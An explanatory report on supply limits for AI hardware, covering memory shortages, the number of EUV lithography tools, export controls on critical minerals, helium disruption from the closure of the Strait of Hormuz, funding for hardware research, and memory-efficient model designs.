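Memory prices are rising more slowly, partly because phone and PC makers can't afford much more. Long-term contracts also cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Some buyers may therefore still be unable to get memory even as price increases slow.

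In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. That figure can't refer to their total output, since SK hynix expects to sell about 25 percent more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. The cuts probably fall on customers without long-term contracts, such as the companies that assemble memory modules for PCs. Team Group, one of these module makers, expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 as contracts take up more of the supply (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*).

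SK hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including volumes still under negotiation, it says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*, 2026). In its third-quarter results, SK hynix (2026) forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030. It also says customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can make. But customers in a shortage have good reason to ask for more than they need, just as data center developers apply for more grid connections than they will use.

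Most of these forecasts come from companies with a commercial interest in them. A memory maker can get better terms if customers fear a long shortage. SemiAnalysis and TrendForce sell market data. KB Securities, which sells securities research, recommended SK hynix and Samsung shares when it warned of an unprecedented shortage. Prices and signed contracts are better evidence than the forecasts, and they show a severe shortage.

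### How many AI chips EUV tools can print

Clean rooms limit chip production in 2026 and 2027, but Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He calculates that making a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 2 million EUV exposures. The 55,000 3-nanometer wafers need about 20 exposures each, or 1.1 million in total, and the rest are for 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.

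Patel assumes that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 0.90 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt per year

He rounds this up to 3.5. The world had 250 to 300 EUV tools in March 2026, and he expected ASML to make about 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. That adds up to about 700 tools, enough for 200 GW of new chips a year if they made nothing else.

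The ASML tools needed for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, or 3 percent of the data center's $38 billion cost. AI companies could easily pay more for them, but ASML can't expand quickly. Each tool needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and the supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. ASML also has to take each finished tool apart, ship it and rebuild it at the customer's fab, which takes many months.

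That delay lowers the 2030 figure, because a tool that leaves ASML late that year won't make any chips until 2031. With only the roughly 600 tools shipped by the end of 2029, the limit would be about 170 GW.

ASML's plans have become more ambitious than Patel expected. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned 30 percent more for 2027 and was studying another 30 percent for 2028. This would mean roughly 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, whereas Patel did not expect 110 until around 2030. In October, ASML (2026) said even this would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to make more in 2028. Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

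The speed of the tools matters even more than their number. ASML's current model is rated at 230 wafers an hour, and a model due in early 2027 will reach 260, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Patel's calculation uses a much lower figure, 75 wafers an hour. Fabs do run below the rated speed, because many layers need longer exposures and many tools are older. But Patel leaves out future improvements for simplicity, and ASML sells upgrades that make installed tools faster without more clean-room space.

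| Change to Patel's calculation | AI chips per year |
|---|---|
| None: 700 tools, 75 wafers an hour, all for AI | 200 GW |
| Only tools shipped by the end of 2029 | 170 GW |
| Half of EUV capacity goes to other chips | 100 GW |
| ASML reaches 110 tools a year in 2028 and stays there | about 215 GW |
| Tools average 100 wafers an hour | about 265 GW |

Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others the same. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers will need some of the capacity, so without faster tools, 100 GW a year is more realistic than 200 GW. Even 100 GW a year is far above the IEA's forecast of 120 GW in total by 2030. At $26 billion per gigawatt, the servers and network equipment alone would cost $2.6 trillion a year, twice what the hyperscalers plan to spend on AI infrastructure in 2027. Money or power could easily become the limit before EUV capacity does.

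ASML's October statement confirms Patel's prediction that EUV tools would become scarce. But the 200 GW figure is a rough estimate based on several uncertain inputs, not a fixed ceiling.

#### Older factories and Chinese tools

Chipmakers could get around the EUV limit by making AI chips with the older 7-nanometer process, which can use deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools. These tools print coarser patterns but are more plentiful. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as some of the Blackwell chips Nvidia released in 2024. That gap might be tolerable in a severe shortage.

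Patel thinks the real gap would be much larger. A large model runs on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. He says Blackwell can run certain models 20 times as fast as Hopper, the previous generation, although it does arithmetic only two or three times as fast.

The 20-fold gain from Hopper to Blackwell is weaker evidence against old factories than it seems. The two use nearly the same manufacturing process, so most of the gain must come from better design and networking. Nvidia could copy some of those improvements in a new 7-nanometer chip, as Patel acknowledges, but not all. Such chips would also use more electricity for the same work, which would make a power shortage worse. Patel thinks companies might still turn to older factories if computing became valuable enough.

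China already makes 7-nanometer chips with DUV tools from ASML, but export controls prevent it from buying EUV tools. Patel expects China to have working EUV tools of its own by 2030 but not to produce many. ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working tool to mass production. Patel guesses, with little confidence, that China could make about 100 DUV tools a year by 2030. China is therefore unlikely to add much EUV capacity this decade, but it could produce many less advanced chips, which Patel doesn't count in his limit.

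### Booms, gluts and cautious suppliers

Memory makers didn't build more fabs when ChatGPT appeared because they had just been through a glut. Demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, and in early 2023 there were 31 weeks' worth of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025). Memory makers lost money that year and largely stopped building new fabs. By the third quarter of 2026, Samsung and SK hynix had less than 10 days' worth in stock.

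Long construction times make such swings likely. Suppose customers want 120 units of memory a year and three makers produce 100 between them. Prices rise, and each maker starts building a fab for another 20 units. Two years later they can produce 160, but demand has grown only to 140. Most of a fab's cost is construction, so each maker would rather sell memory at a low price than leave its fab idle, and prices collapse.

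Each maker protects itself best by building less than its customers ask for. IDC (2026), which like TechInsights sells market data, lists this restraint as one cause of the current shortage. Patel describes similar caution throughout the supply chain. Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer chips than AI developers ask for, and the suppliers of tools and parts plan for fewer still.

This caution delayed memory makers' response to AI demand by years. Patel says the extra demand took about a year to raise memory prices, and makers took another three to six months to start building fabs. Fabs take two years to build, so he expects little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028.

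Memory makers are now trying to expand without repeating the oversupply of 2023. SK hynix is building the outer structures of new fabs early but will open their clean rooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. An empty shell costs far less than a full set of tools, and having one ready shortens the next expansion. SK hynix also asks customers with long-term contracts for deposits so that they share the risk.

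Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, argues that such contracts are, for now, replacing the old pattern of boom and bust. They will probably make the next downturn milder, but they cover only a little more than half of SK hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028, and their prices can move within an agreed range. They also depend on customers being able to pay.

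*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists future overcapacity among the risks of the memory boom. In June, SK, Samsung and the internet company Naver had already announced plans for $880 billion of chip plants and data centers, according to *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion* (Gray, 2026). China's CXMT, which has about a tenth of the DRAM market, could also push prices down as it grows.

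In late November, TrendForce forecast in its main scenario that ordinary DRAM prices would fall from the first quarter of 2028, as new fabs open and server sales grow more slowly, according to UDN's *DRAM漲價潮恐反轉* (2026). In its pessimistic scenario, prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027, because smaller cloud companies cut investment and server makers use up their stocks instead of buying more. Chinese cloud companies had already reduced their orders, though North American ones took most of the memory this freed.

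SK hynix's forecast of a shortage through 2030 is hard to reconcile with this. HBM could stay scarce while ordinary DRAM gets cheaper, but not for long, since makers can move wafers between the two. Investors also doubt that the boom will last. Before SK hynix reported its results in October, its shares and Samsung's were trading at about three times the next year's expected profits, a price that makes sense only if those profits will soon fall sharply.

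A glut would make AI hardware cheaper for a while. If memory makes up half the cost of new equipment and its price halves, the same budget buys a third more equipment. But a glut could lead memory makers to stop building fabs again, and companies that later needed more memory would have to wait at least two years for new ones.

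## 2023–2026: Minerals, gases and the war in Iran

Chip factories and data centers also need metals, minerals and gases, most of which cost very little compared with the finished hardware. A material can be scarce because there is too little of it in the ground, because only one or two countries refine it, or because new mines and plants take years to open.

### Reserves, refiners and delays

The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes yearly estimates of how much of each material the world produces and how much is left.

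| Material | Main use in AI hardware | Years left at 2025 output | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Wiring and transformers | 43 | China refines 48% |
| Gallium | Power electronics and lasers | over 1,000 | China produces 99% |
| Germanium | Optical fiber | unknown | China, share unknown |
| Rare earths | Magnets in motors and disk drives | about 190 | China mines 69% and refines over 90% |
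| Helium | Cooling and protecting wafers | about 210 | US 43%, Qatar 33% |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | unknown | One town in North Carolina |

For copper and rare earths, the number of years is based on reserves, the deposits that companies can profitably mine today. For gallium and helium, it is based on everything geologists have identified, much of which may never be worth extracting. Exploration also keeps adding to reserves, so these figures don't predict when supplies will run out. None of the four materials with an estimate will run out this decade.

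USGS breaks down demand by industry but does not count AI separately, so its share of copper use can only be estimated roughly. The IEA forecasts 120 GW of new data centers by 2030, or 24 GW a year. If each gigawatt takes 30,000 tons of copper, in line with common industry estimates, data centers will use about 720,000 tons a year. In *Copper*, Flanagan (2026) puts world refined output at 29 million tons, so the data centers' share would be about 2.5 percent, not counting new power lines. At the 2025 US price of $4.80 a pound, the copper for a gigawatt costs around $320 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center.

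AI companies can therefore outbid most other buyers of copper, and utilities can use aluminum in many power cables. But copper supply can't expand quickly, because a large new mine often takes more than ten years to plan and build. The price reached a record in 2025, but analysts attributed the increase mainly to uncertainty about US tariffs, so it is weak evidence of a shortage.

Gallium has too few refiners. Producers recover it as a byproduct from bauxite, the ore of aluminum, which contains an average of 50 grams of gallium per ton (Schnebele 2026, *Gallium*). A plant that processes a million tons of bauxite a year therefore handles about 50,000 kilograms of gallium, and recovering 40 percent of it would cover all US consumption. But the US market is worth only about $11 million a year at 2025 import prices, and China can produce 700,000 kilograms a year more than it does now, enough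 to put a new competitor out of business. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production between 2013 and 2016.

China also mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* reports that China mined 270,000 tons in 2025 and the United States 51,000. The world total was 390,000 tons, according to USGS figures in tsm-hub's *Rare earths*. China refines an even larger share, and in 2023 it banned exports of its refining technology.

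Most of the high-purity quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon comes from two companies' mines in Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped mining at both companies in September 2024. They restarted within weeks, and stocks along the supply chain were large enough to prevent a chip shortage.

### China's export controls

In August 2023, China began requiring licenses for exports of gallium and germanium. In December 2024, it banned sales of both to the United States in retaliation for tighter American limits on chip technology. The restrictions affected the two metals quite differently.

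| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium price in China, per kg | $240 (June 2023) | $420 (October 2024) |
| US imports of gallium metal | 11,000 kg (2024) | 25,000 kg (2025) |
| Germanium price in Europe, per kg | $1,392 (2023) | $4,100 (2025) |
| China's germanium metal exports, January–September | 36,656 kg (2023) | 7,520 kg (2025) |
| US imports of germanium metal | 21,000 kg (2024) | 7,000 kg (2025) |

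Gallium buyers evidently found ways around China's ban on exports to the US. US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in the year of the ban, at prices about 30 percent higher. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban had caused shortages and led some companies to ship through third countries.

Germanium was harder to replace because China cut its worldwide exports by 80 percent in two years, which left less to reroute. Even so, total US imports fell by only a quarter. Buyers brought in more germanium dioxide, a compound used in fiber optics, probably to get ahead of possible US tariffs on Canadian goods, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

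The high price did little to increase supply because germanium is also a byproduct, mostly of zinc. A Tennessee zinc mine whose ore contains germanium closed in November 2023 and stayed closed while the price of germanium tripled. Such a mine earns most of its money from zinc, so the price of germanium has little influence on whether it opens.

China extended its controls to seven rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over US tariffs. In October it added five more and claimed authority over some foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. A month later, as part of a trade truce, it suspended both the October rules and its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by about two months.

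In December 2026, the controls stand as follows:

- Exporters still need licenses for gallium and germanium. The ban on US sales is on hold until January 27, 2027, but China still prohibits sales to the US military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).
- Exporters also need licenses for the seven rare earths of April 2025, which include dysprosium and terbium for high-performance magnets. China has given some exporters general licenses, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026).
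- The October 2025 rules are on hold until January 10, 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

The controls have had more effect on diplomacy than on AI hardware. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits them with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. All US imports of germanium metal and dioxide cost about $66 million in 2025, so AI companies could easily afford three times the price, but offering more money doesn't help a buyer who has been refused a license.

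Short suspensions also make it risky to invest in refineries elsewhere, because a plant that is profitable under a ban could lose money as soon as China lifts it. Companies have announced gallium projects in five countries, and the US government has granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Shipping mostly stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. This cut off about a third of the world's helium and about a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is natural gas chilled into a liquid for shipping.

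Qatar separates helium from natural gas at its Ras Laffan complex. The country produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, according to *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026). Iranian strikes in March destroyed equipment that had supplied 17 percent of Qatar's liquefied natural gas exports, and Qatar expects repairs to take three to five years.

The strait never fully reopened. Iran lifted its blockade in June but declared the strait closed again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). In July an attack damaged a Qatari tanker, and in August no Qatari LNG tankers visibly passed through. By November Qatar was exporting about 3.3 million tons of LNG a month, half the prewar amount, mostly on ships with their tracking signals switched off, according to The National's *Qatar LNG exports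 hit highest level since war began despite disruption* (2026).

### The case that chipmakers would outbid others

Josh You of Epoch AI argued in April that even a long closure probably wouldn't interrupt the production of AI chips. In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), he began with electricity. Taiwan and South Korea generate 30 to 40 percent of theirs from gas, and Asian gas prices had already risen about 70 percent. TSMC used 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, or 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity:

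25 billion kWh × NT$3.81 ≈ NT$95 billion ≈ $3 billion

Electricity cost TSMC about 3.3 percent of its revenue, which was about $90 billion. If half of that revenue is operating profit, the price of electricity would have to rise about 16-fold to eliminate the profit.

Nvidia could also help pay for TSMC's electricity. In You's example, Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If the full $10,000 went to TSMC, about $330 of it would pay for electricity, which is less than 1 percent of the GPU's price.

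Helium costs chipmakers far less. They use 20 to 24 percent of the world's supply, or up to about 46 million cubic meters a year. At the 2025 base price of $12 per cubic meter, that comes to about $550 million, or 0.03 percent of the $1,655 billion of chips the industry expects to sell in 2026. Tripling the price would raise the share to only 0.1 percent.

You was less confident about helium than about electricity, but he thought the most profitable chipmakers were unlikely to go without helium. He was more worried about Gulf investment in AI. He also expected high energy prices to stop some planned data centers in Europe and Asia, though not those already running.

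US data centers had more protection because American LNG terminals were already exporting at capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid up US gas prices in the short run. This protection weakens as export capacity grows. US exports reached a record 12 million tons in November, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *US LNG Exports Hit 12 Million Ton Record in November* (2026).

### The case that nothing can replace helium

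Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* is more pessimistic. Chip factories use helium to cool EUV tools and wafers, carry reactive gases and find leaks in vacuum chambers. According to the article, none of these uses has a workable substitute. Factories need more helium per wafer as they use more EUV. Most hard drives of 10 terabytes or more also contain helium, so a shortage can affect data storage.

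Other users can give up helium, so the lack of a substitute in chip factories doesn't refute You's argument. Goodin reports that welders can use argon, divers can use argon or hydrogen, and hydrogen can lift some balloons and airships. These three uses account for 30 percent of US helium consumption. If the rest of the world used helium in similar proportions, replacing most of the helium in these uses would nearly make up for the loss of Qatar's third. But users who need extreme cold can't switch. Many hospital scanners and research magnets, for example, work only with liquid helium.

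The more serious objection concerned delivery. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar. Both had become very dependent on Qatar despite four earlier global helium shortages.

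Liquid helium travels in special containers that keep it cold for only 35 to 48 days before it starts to boil off, according to The Oregon Group, an investment research firm. About 200 of these containers were stuck in the Middle East. In Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned in March that an outage longer than about two weeks could force distributors to move equipment and approve new suppliers, which might take months.

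### What happened by late 2026

Chipmakers found other suppliers. The US share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4 percent in 2025 to nearly 60 percent in the first half of 2026, according to UDN. Two of those six months came before the war, so the share was probably higher by June. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reported that the United States had also become the largest helium supplier to South Korea and Japan by July.

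The helium shortage has not visibly reduced chip output. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) cites a chemist who had heard of no plant shutdowns by November. TSMC raised its sales forecast during the war, though sales figures partly reflect higher prices. SK hynix still expected its DRAM shipments, measured by amount of memory, to grow in the fourth quarter. Rapid growth that year may still have hidden some lost output.

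As a result, other users paid higher prices and received smaller deliveries. The price of helium for immediate delivery had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. One supplier offered a University of Chicago lab half the helium the lab had used the year before, and the lab had to choose which of its research magnets to give up. The lab found a second supplier, which soon warned that it was about to run out.

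Distributors also rationed helium among their existing customers, so the richest buyers could not simply take whatever they wanted. One of those customers was Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota company that makes chips for cars, data centers and the military. Polar had two other suppliers and still planned to double its capacity. A small chipmaker with one supplier could have been in much more trouble, even though helium was a tiny part of its costs.

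US helium exports rose 70 percent after the war began, according to CBS News. If this refers to volume, the increase is about 27 million cubic meters a year, less than half of Qatar's former output. It would take more than half of the 51 million cubic meters that American users consumed in 2025, unless suppliers covered it from storage or new production. Some suppliers were drawing on finite reserves in underground salt caverns.

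Natural gas prices in Asia and Europe were about double their prewar levels by late November, the Syrian news agency SANA reported, citing Bloomberg. Even if TSMC's electricity price had doubled, its 2024 bill would have risen by only about $3 billion. The actual increase was probably smaller, since gas supplies less than half of Taiwan's electricity.

### When money is not enough

You's prediction has held up so far, but it depended on other countries' helium reaching Asia. Without Qatar, the world still produced about 127 million cubic meters of helium a year, almost three times what chipmakers need. Without the United States as well, it would produce only 46 million, about as much as chipmakers use. Russia produces 18 million of that, and US and EU sanctions prohibit importing Russian helium.

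Governments can stop exports whatever buyers offer to pay. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, wrote that the ban suggested China expected supply risks to last. China produces less than 2 percent of the world's helium, so its ban had little effect. A similar ban by the United States could stop factories in Taiwan and South Korea. In October, the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials. The listing can help producers get federal money but does not restrict exports.

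Governments can also decide who gets electricity. In You's view, Taiwan and South Korea would protect chip factories and cut off other businesses first, and the United States might step in to secure Taiwan's gas. Chipmakers would then get electricity because governments considered them important, not because they had outbid other buyers.

Most of the lost helium could return fairly quickly if ships could leave the Gulf safely. Qatar expected damage at Ras Laffan to reduce its helium exports by 14 percent, a loss of only about 5 percent of world supply. In Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), Kornbluth says the shortage would probably end at once if the strait opened. Rebuilding the supply chain would probably take somewhat longer, because distributors have to bring containers back and refill them. Investors in new helium plants face the same risk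 as investors in gallium refineries, because prices could fall if the strait reopens.

Gallium is much easier to store than helium, but users don't keep much of it. American consumers held about 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, enough for nine weeks. If China cut off all exports and enforced the ban in third countries, those stocks would run out long before anyone could build a new refinery.

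## 2012–2026: Which kinds of AI hardware get research money

Nearly all AI chips in use are of one broad type, which multiplies large tables of numbers and relies on high-bandwidth memory. Other designs might need less power or less of this scarce memory, but finding out takes years and a great deal of money.

### The hardware lottery

An AI research idea can win because it suits existing chips and software, even if a rival idea is better. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea that runs fast on existing chips gives researchers better results for the same budget, so more of them adopt it and write software for it. Chipmakers then design their next chips around it. A rival that runs at a tenth of the speed has to learn ten times as much from each operation to match it.

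Hooker's main example is the neural network. Backpropagation is a method for calculating how to adjust a network's internal numbers. Researchers had invented it several times by 1988, and in 1989 they were using it on image-recognition networks. Most of the field still took decades to accept deep networks, largely because ordinary processors ran them poorly. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

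A later case is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to track how an object's parts fit together. Two Google researchers reported in 2019 that it ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

Neural networks were delayed for a long time but eventually succeeded. Good ideas that failed permanently are much harder to identify, because nobody developed them far enough to tell whether they would have worked. Hooker concedes that there is little evidence on how an idea would have done with different hardware.

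*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. It suggests that chips built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it in several steps. The example is weak because text diffusion works on many words at once, which suits GPUs well, and Google and the startup Inception both presented fast text diffusion models in 2025.

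One reply to Hooker, supported by much of her own evidence, is that general-purpose chips succeeded because they were cheaper and more flexible. When she wrote, developing a new chip took two to three years and typically cost $30–80 million. At $80 million, the design adds $80,000 to the cost of each chip if the maker sells a thousand, but $80 if it sells a million. A specialized chip also pays off only if its use lasts more than about three years. When transformers appeared in 2017, anyone with GPUs could run them by writing new software.

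GPUs still bring in about 80 percent of AI chip revenue. Patel and Singh conclude that specialized chips do better only on stable, very high-volume workloads. That explains why buyers chose GPUs, but it isn't evidence that the ideas GPUs run best are better than others.

Chipmakers can also adapt their chips to research if customers want them to. In 2020 Hooker pointed out that chips could gain little from pruning, which sets many of a network's numbers to zero so that calculations with them can be skipped. Recent chips can skip these calculations if exactly two in every four numbers are zero. Irregular patterns of zeros could save more, but they still run poorly.

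Software gives established chips a further advantage. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. The article predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A new chip therefore has to be much better than a GPU to justify rewriting software for it.

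### Who pays for hardware research

Chip companies pay for most AI hardware research, and they spend mainly on products they can sell within a few years. The amounts below cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $12.9 billion in the year to January 2025 | Its own chips, networks and software |
| Investors in Cerebras | $1.1 billion in September 2025 | Chips the size of a whole wafer |
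| Investors in Unconventional AI | $475 million in December 2025 | Analog and brain-inspired computing |
| Investors in Lightmatter | $400 million in October 2024 | Optical links between chips |
| US CHIPS Act of 2022 | $11 billion over five years | Chip research programs |
| DARPA | $1.5 billion over five years from 2018 | New materials, designs and design tools |
| ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research | £42 million from 2024 | Making AI hardware 1,000 times cheaper |
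| China's third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) from 2024 | Mostly factories and equipment |

Nvidia spends as much on research in two days as ARIA's whole program costs. In the first nine months of the financial year after the one shown, it spent slightly more on research than in all of the year shown.

American public funding has become less predictable. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back $7.4 billion of CHIPS Act money from Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national chip research center. The department has since used some of the act's research money to buy stakes in companies, including up to $150 million for xLight, a startup that is developing a new light source for EUV tools. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research in computing, canceled more than a thousand grants in 2025. The White House then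 proposed cutting the foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026. Congress approved about $8.75 billion, but such proposals make it hard for a laboratory to plan a five-year chip project.

Hooker thought public money was far too scarce even before these cuts, because hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop and few investors will wait that long.

Universities can still make small test chips, usually with older manufacturing processes and by sharing a wafer with other designs. They can't afford a full-size chip on a leading process, and they also struggle to test whether a new idea works on a large model. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A server with eight H100s, at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, would need three years:

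3.1 × 10²³ ÷ (8 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 97 million seconds

The same server would take about 5,000 years to train Grok 4. Academic researchers therefore usually test new hardware on small models, and companies have good reason to doubt that the results will hold for large ones.

### Analog, optical and brain-inspired chips

Moving data often takes far more energy than calculating with it, so several alternative designs try to move less. An analog chip does the arithmetic inside the memory. It stores each of the network's internal numbers, or weights, as the conductance *G* of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages *V*, and the devices share a wire on which their currents add up:

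current = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

This is the sum of products that neural networks need, and the chip gets it without fetching any weights. In 2023, IBM reported a chip of this kind that did up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about four times the H100's theoretical peak for 8-bit arithmetic. The comparison somewhat overstates the analog chip's advantage, because its devices are noisy and its calculations are less exact.

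Model size is a bigger problem. IBM needed five chips to hold a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights. At 9 million weights per chip, a language model with 70 billion weights would need almost 8,000 chips. To compete, a manufacturer would have to pack the devices far more densely and keep their conductance from drifting, which would probably require a new production process as well as a new design.

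An optical chip represents numbers by the strength of light beams and multiplies them as the beams pass through tiny adjustable components. The light loses little energy on the way. In 2025 Lightmatter reported a processor that ran standard image and language networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 1.4 trillion for an H100, a GPU from 2022. The optical processor was less efficient because lasers, memory and the circuits that convert between light and electricity also use power.

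Optical links between chips are much closer to wide use, and Lightmatter now concentrates on them. They fit into existing systems, so customers can buy them without changing their models.

Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips save energy because each artificial neuron sends a brief pulse only when its input passes a threshold, and is idle most of the time. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion such neurons on 1,152 chips and draws at most 2,600 watts. But a standard transformer keeps most of its units busy at every step, so it gains little from hardware that saves power when idle. Developers would need large models designed for pulses, and nobody has trained one that competes with the leading language models. Investors have little reason to fund either the models or the hardware before the other exists.

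Patel and Singh judge that neither optical nor brain-inspired processors are ready for leading AI models. They see more near-term promise in adding small digital processors to ordinary memory chips. But these modified chips have to compete for factory space with standard HBM, and during the memory shortage, memory makers can sell all the standard HBM they produce.

### A plan for a thousandfold improvement

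In March 2026, thirty researchers from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google, IBM and OpenAI published a ten-year plan, *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong et al., 2026). They want to make AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient, with efficiency defined as "intelligence per joule", or useful performance per unit of energy.

The goal of a 1,000-fold gain in ten years requires efficiency to double every year. Leading chips have been improving by about 40 percent a year. At that rate they would become about 29 times as efficient in ten years, and better models and software would have to supply the remaining factor of about 35. Even with more time, better conventional chips alone probably could not reach 1,000-fold, since Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that they can improve only about 130-fold over Nvidia's B200 in 16-bit arithmetic.

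Chen and colleagues propose stacking memory and processors in many thin layers so data travels a very short distance. They also want AI tools to automate much of chip design, because chips take years to develop while AI models change within months. For universities, they recommend shared facilities and an expansion of the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives academics access to computers, data and models. They argue that companies focus on large language models and data centers, which leaves more unusual research to academics.

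The proposed shared facilities would provide what universities can't afford. The efficiency target is less useful because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. If the target means the cost of reaching a fixed test score, software may already be improving faster than the plan requires. Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some people who wrote the plan also work for startups that sell the kinds of chip it recommends, such as EnCharge AI, which makes analog chips.

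### How scarcity changes designs

Existing chips and models have changed a great deal in response to shortages, without any new physics. Most of the changes save memory, because a chip that generates text spends most of its time waiting for data. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it has to do about 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. When it writes one token for one user, it reads each two-byte weight once and does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. At one operation per byte, the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

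Serving many users together helps, because the chip can use each weight for all of them. Storing each weight in fewer bits also helps. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which requires five H100s. At 4 bits they take up 88 gigabytes and fit on two. One widely used method can make this conversion in a few GPU-hours with little loss of accuracy. The numbers that pass through the network while it runs are harder to shrink, because a few of them are around 100 times as large as the rest, and rounding them all to the same coarse scale erases the small ones.

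Model designers have also cut the memory that each conversation needs. A transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far and rereads them each time it writes another. The size of this cache is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where a head is one of several parallel units that look for relationships between tokens. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 64 heads, but groups of eight heads share one set of keys and values:

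2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 131,072 × 2 bytes ≈ 43 gigabytes

Without sharing, a conversation of that length would need 344 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further by compressing the keys and values together, which cut the cache to about a tenth of its size without sharing, at similar or better quality.

Some designs save one scarce resource by using more of another. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. Mixtral, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights, so it needs roughly a quarter of the arithmetic it would need if it used them all. But it still has to keep all 93 gigabytes of weights in memory, so the tradeoff becomes less favorable as memory gets more expensive.

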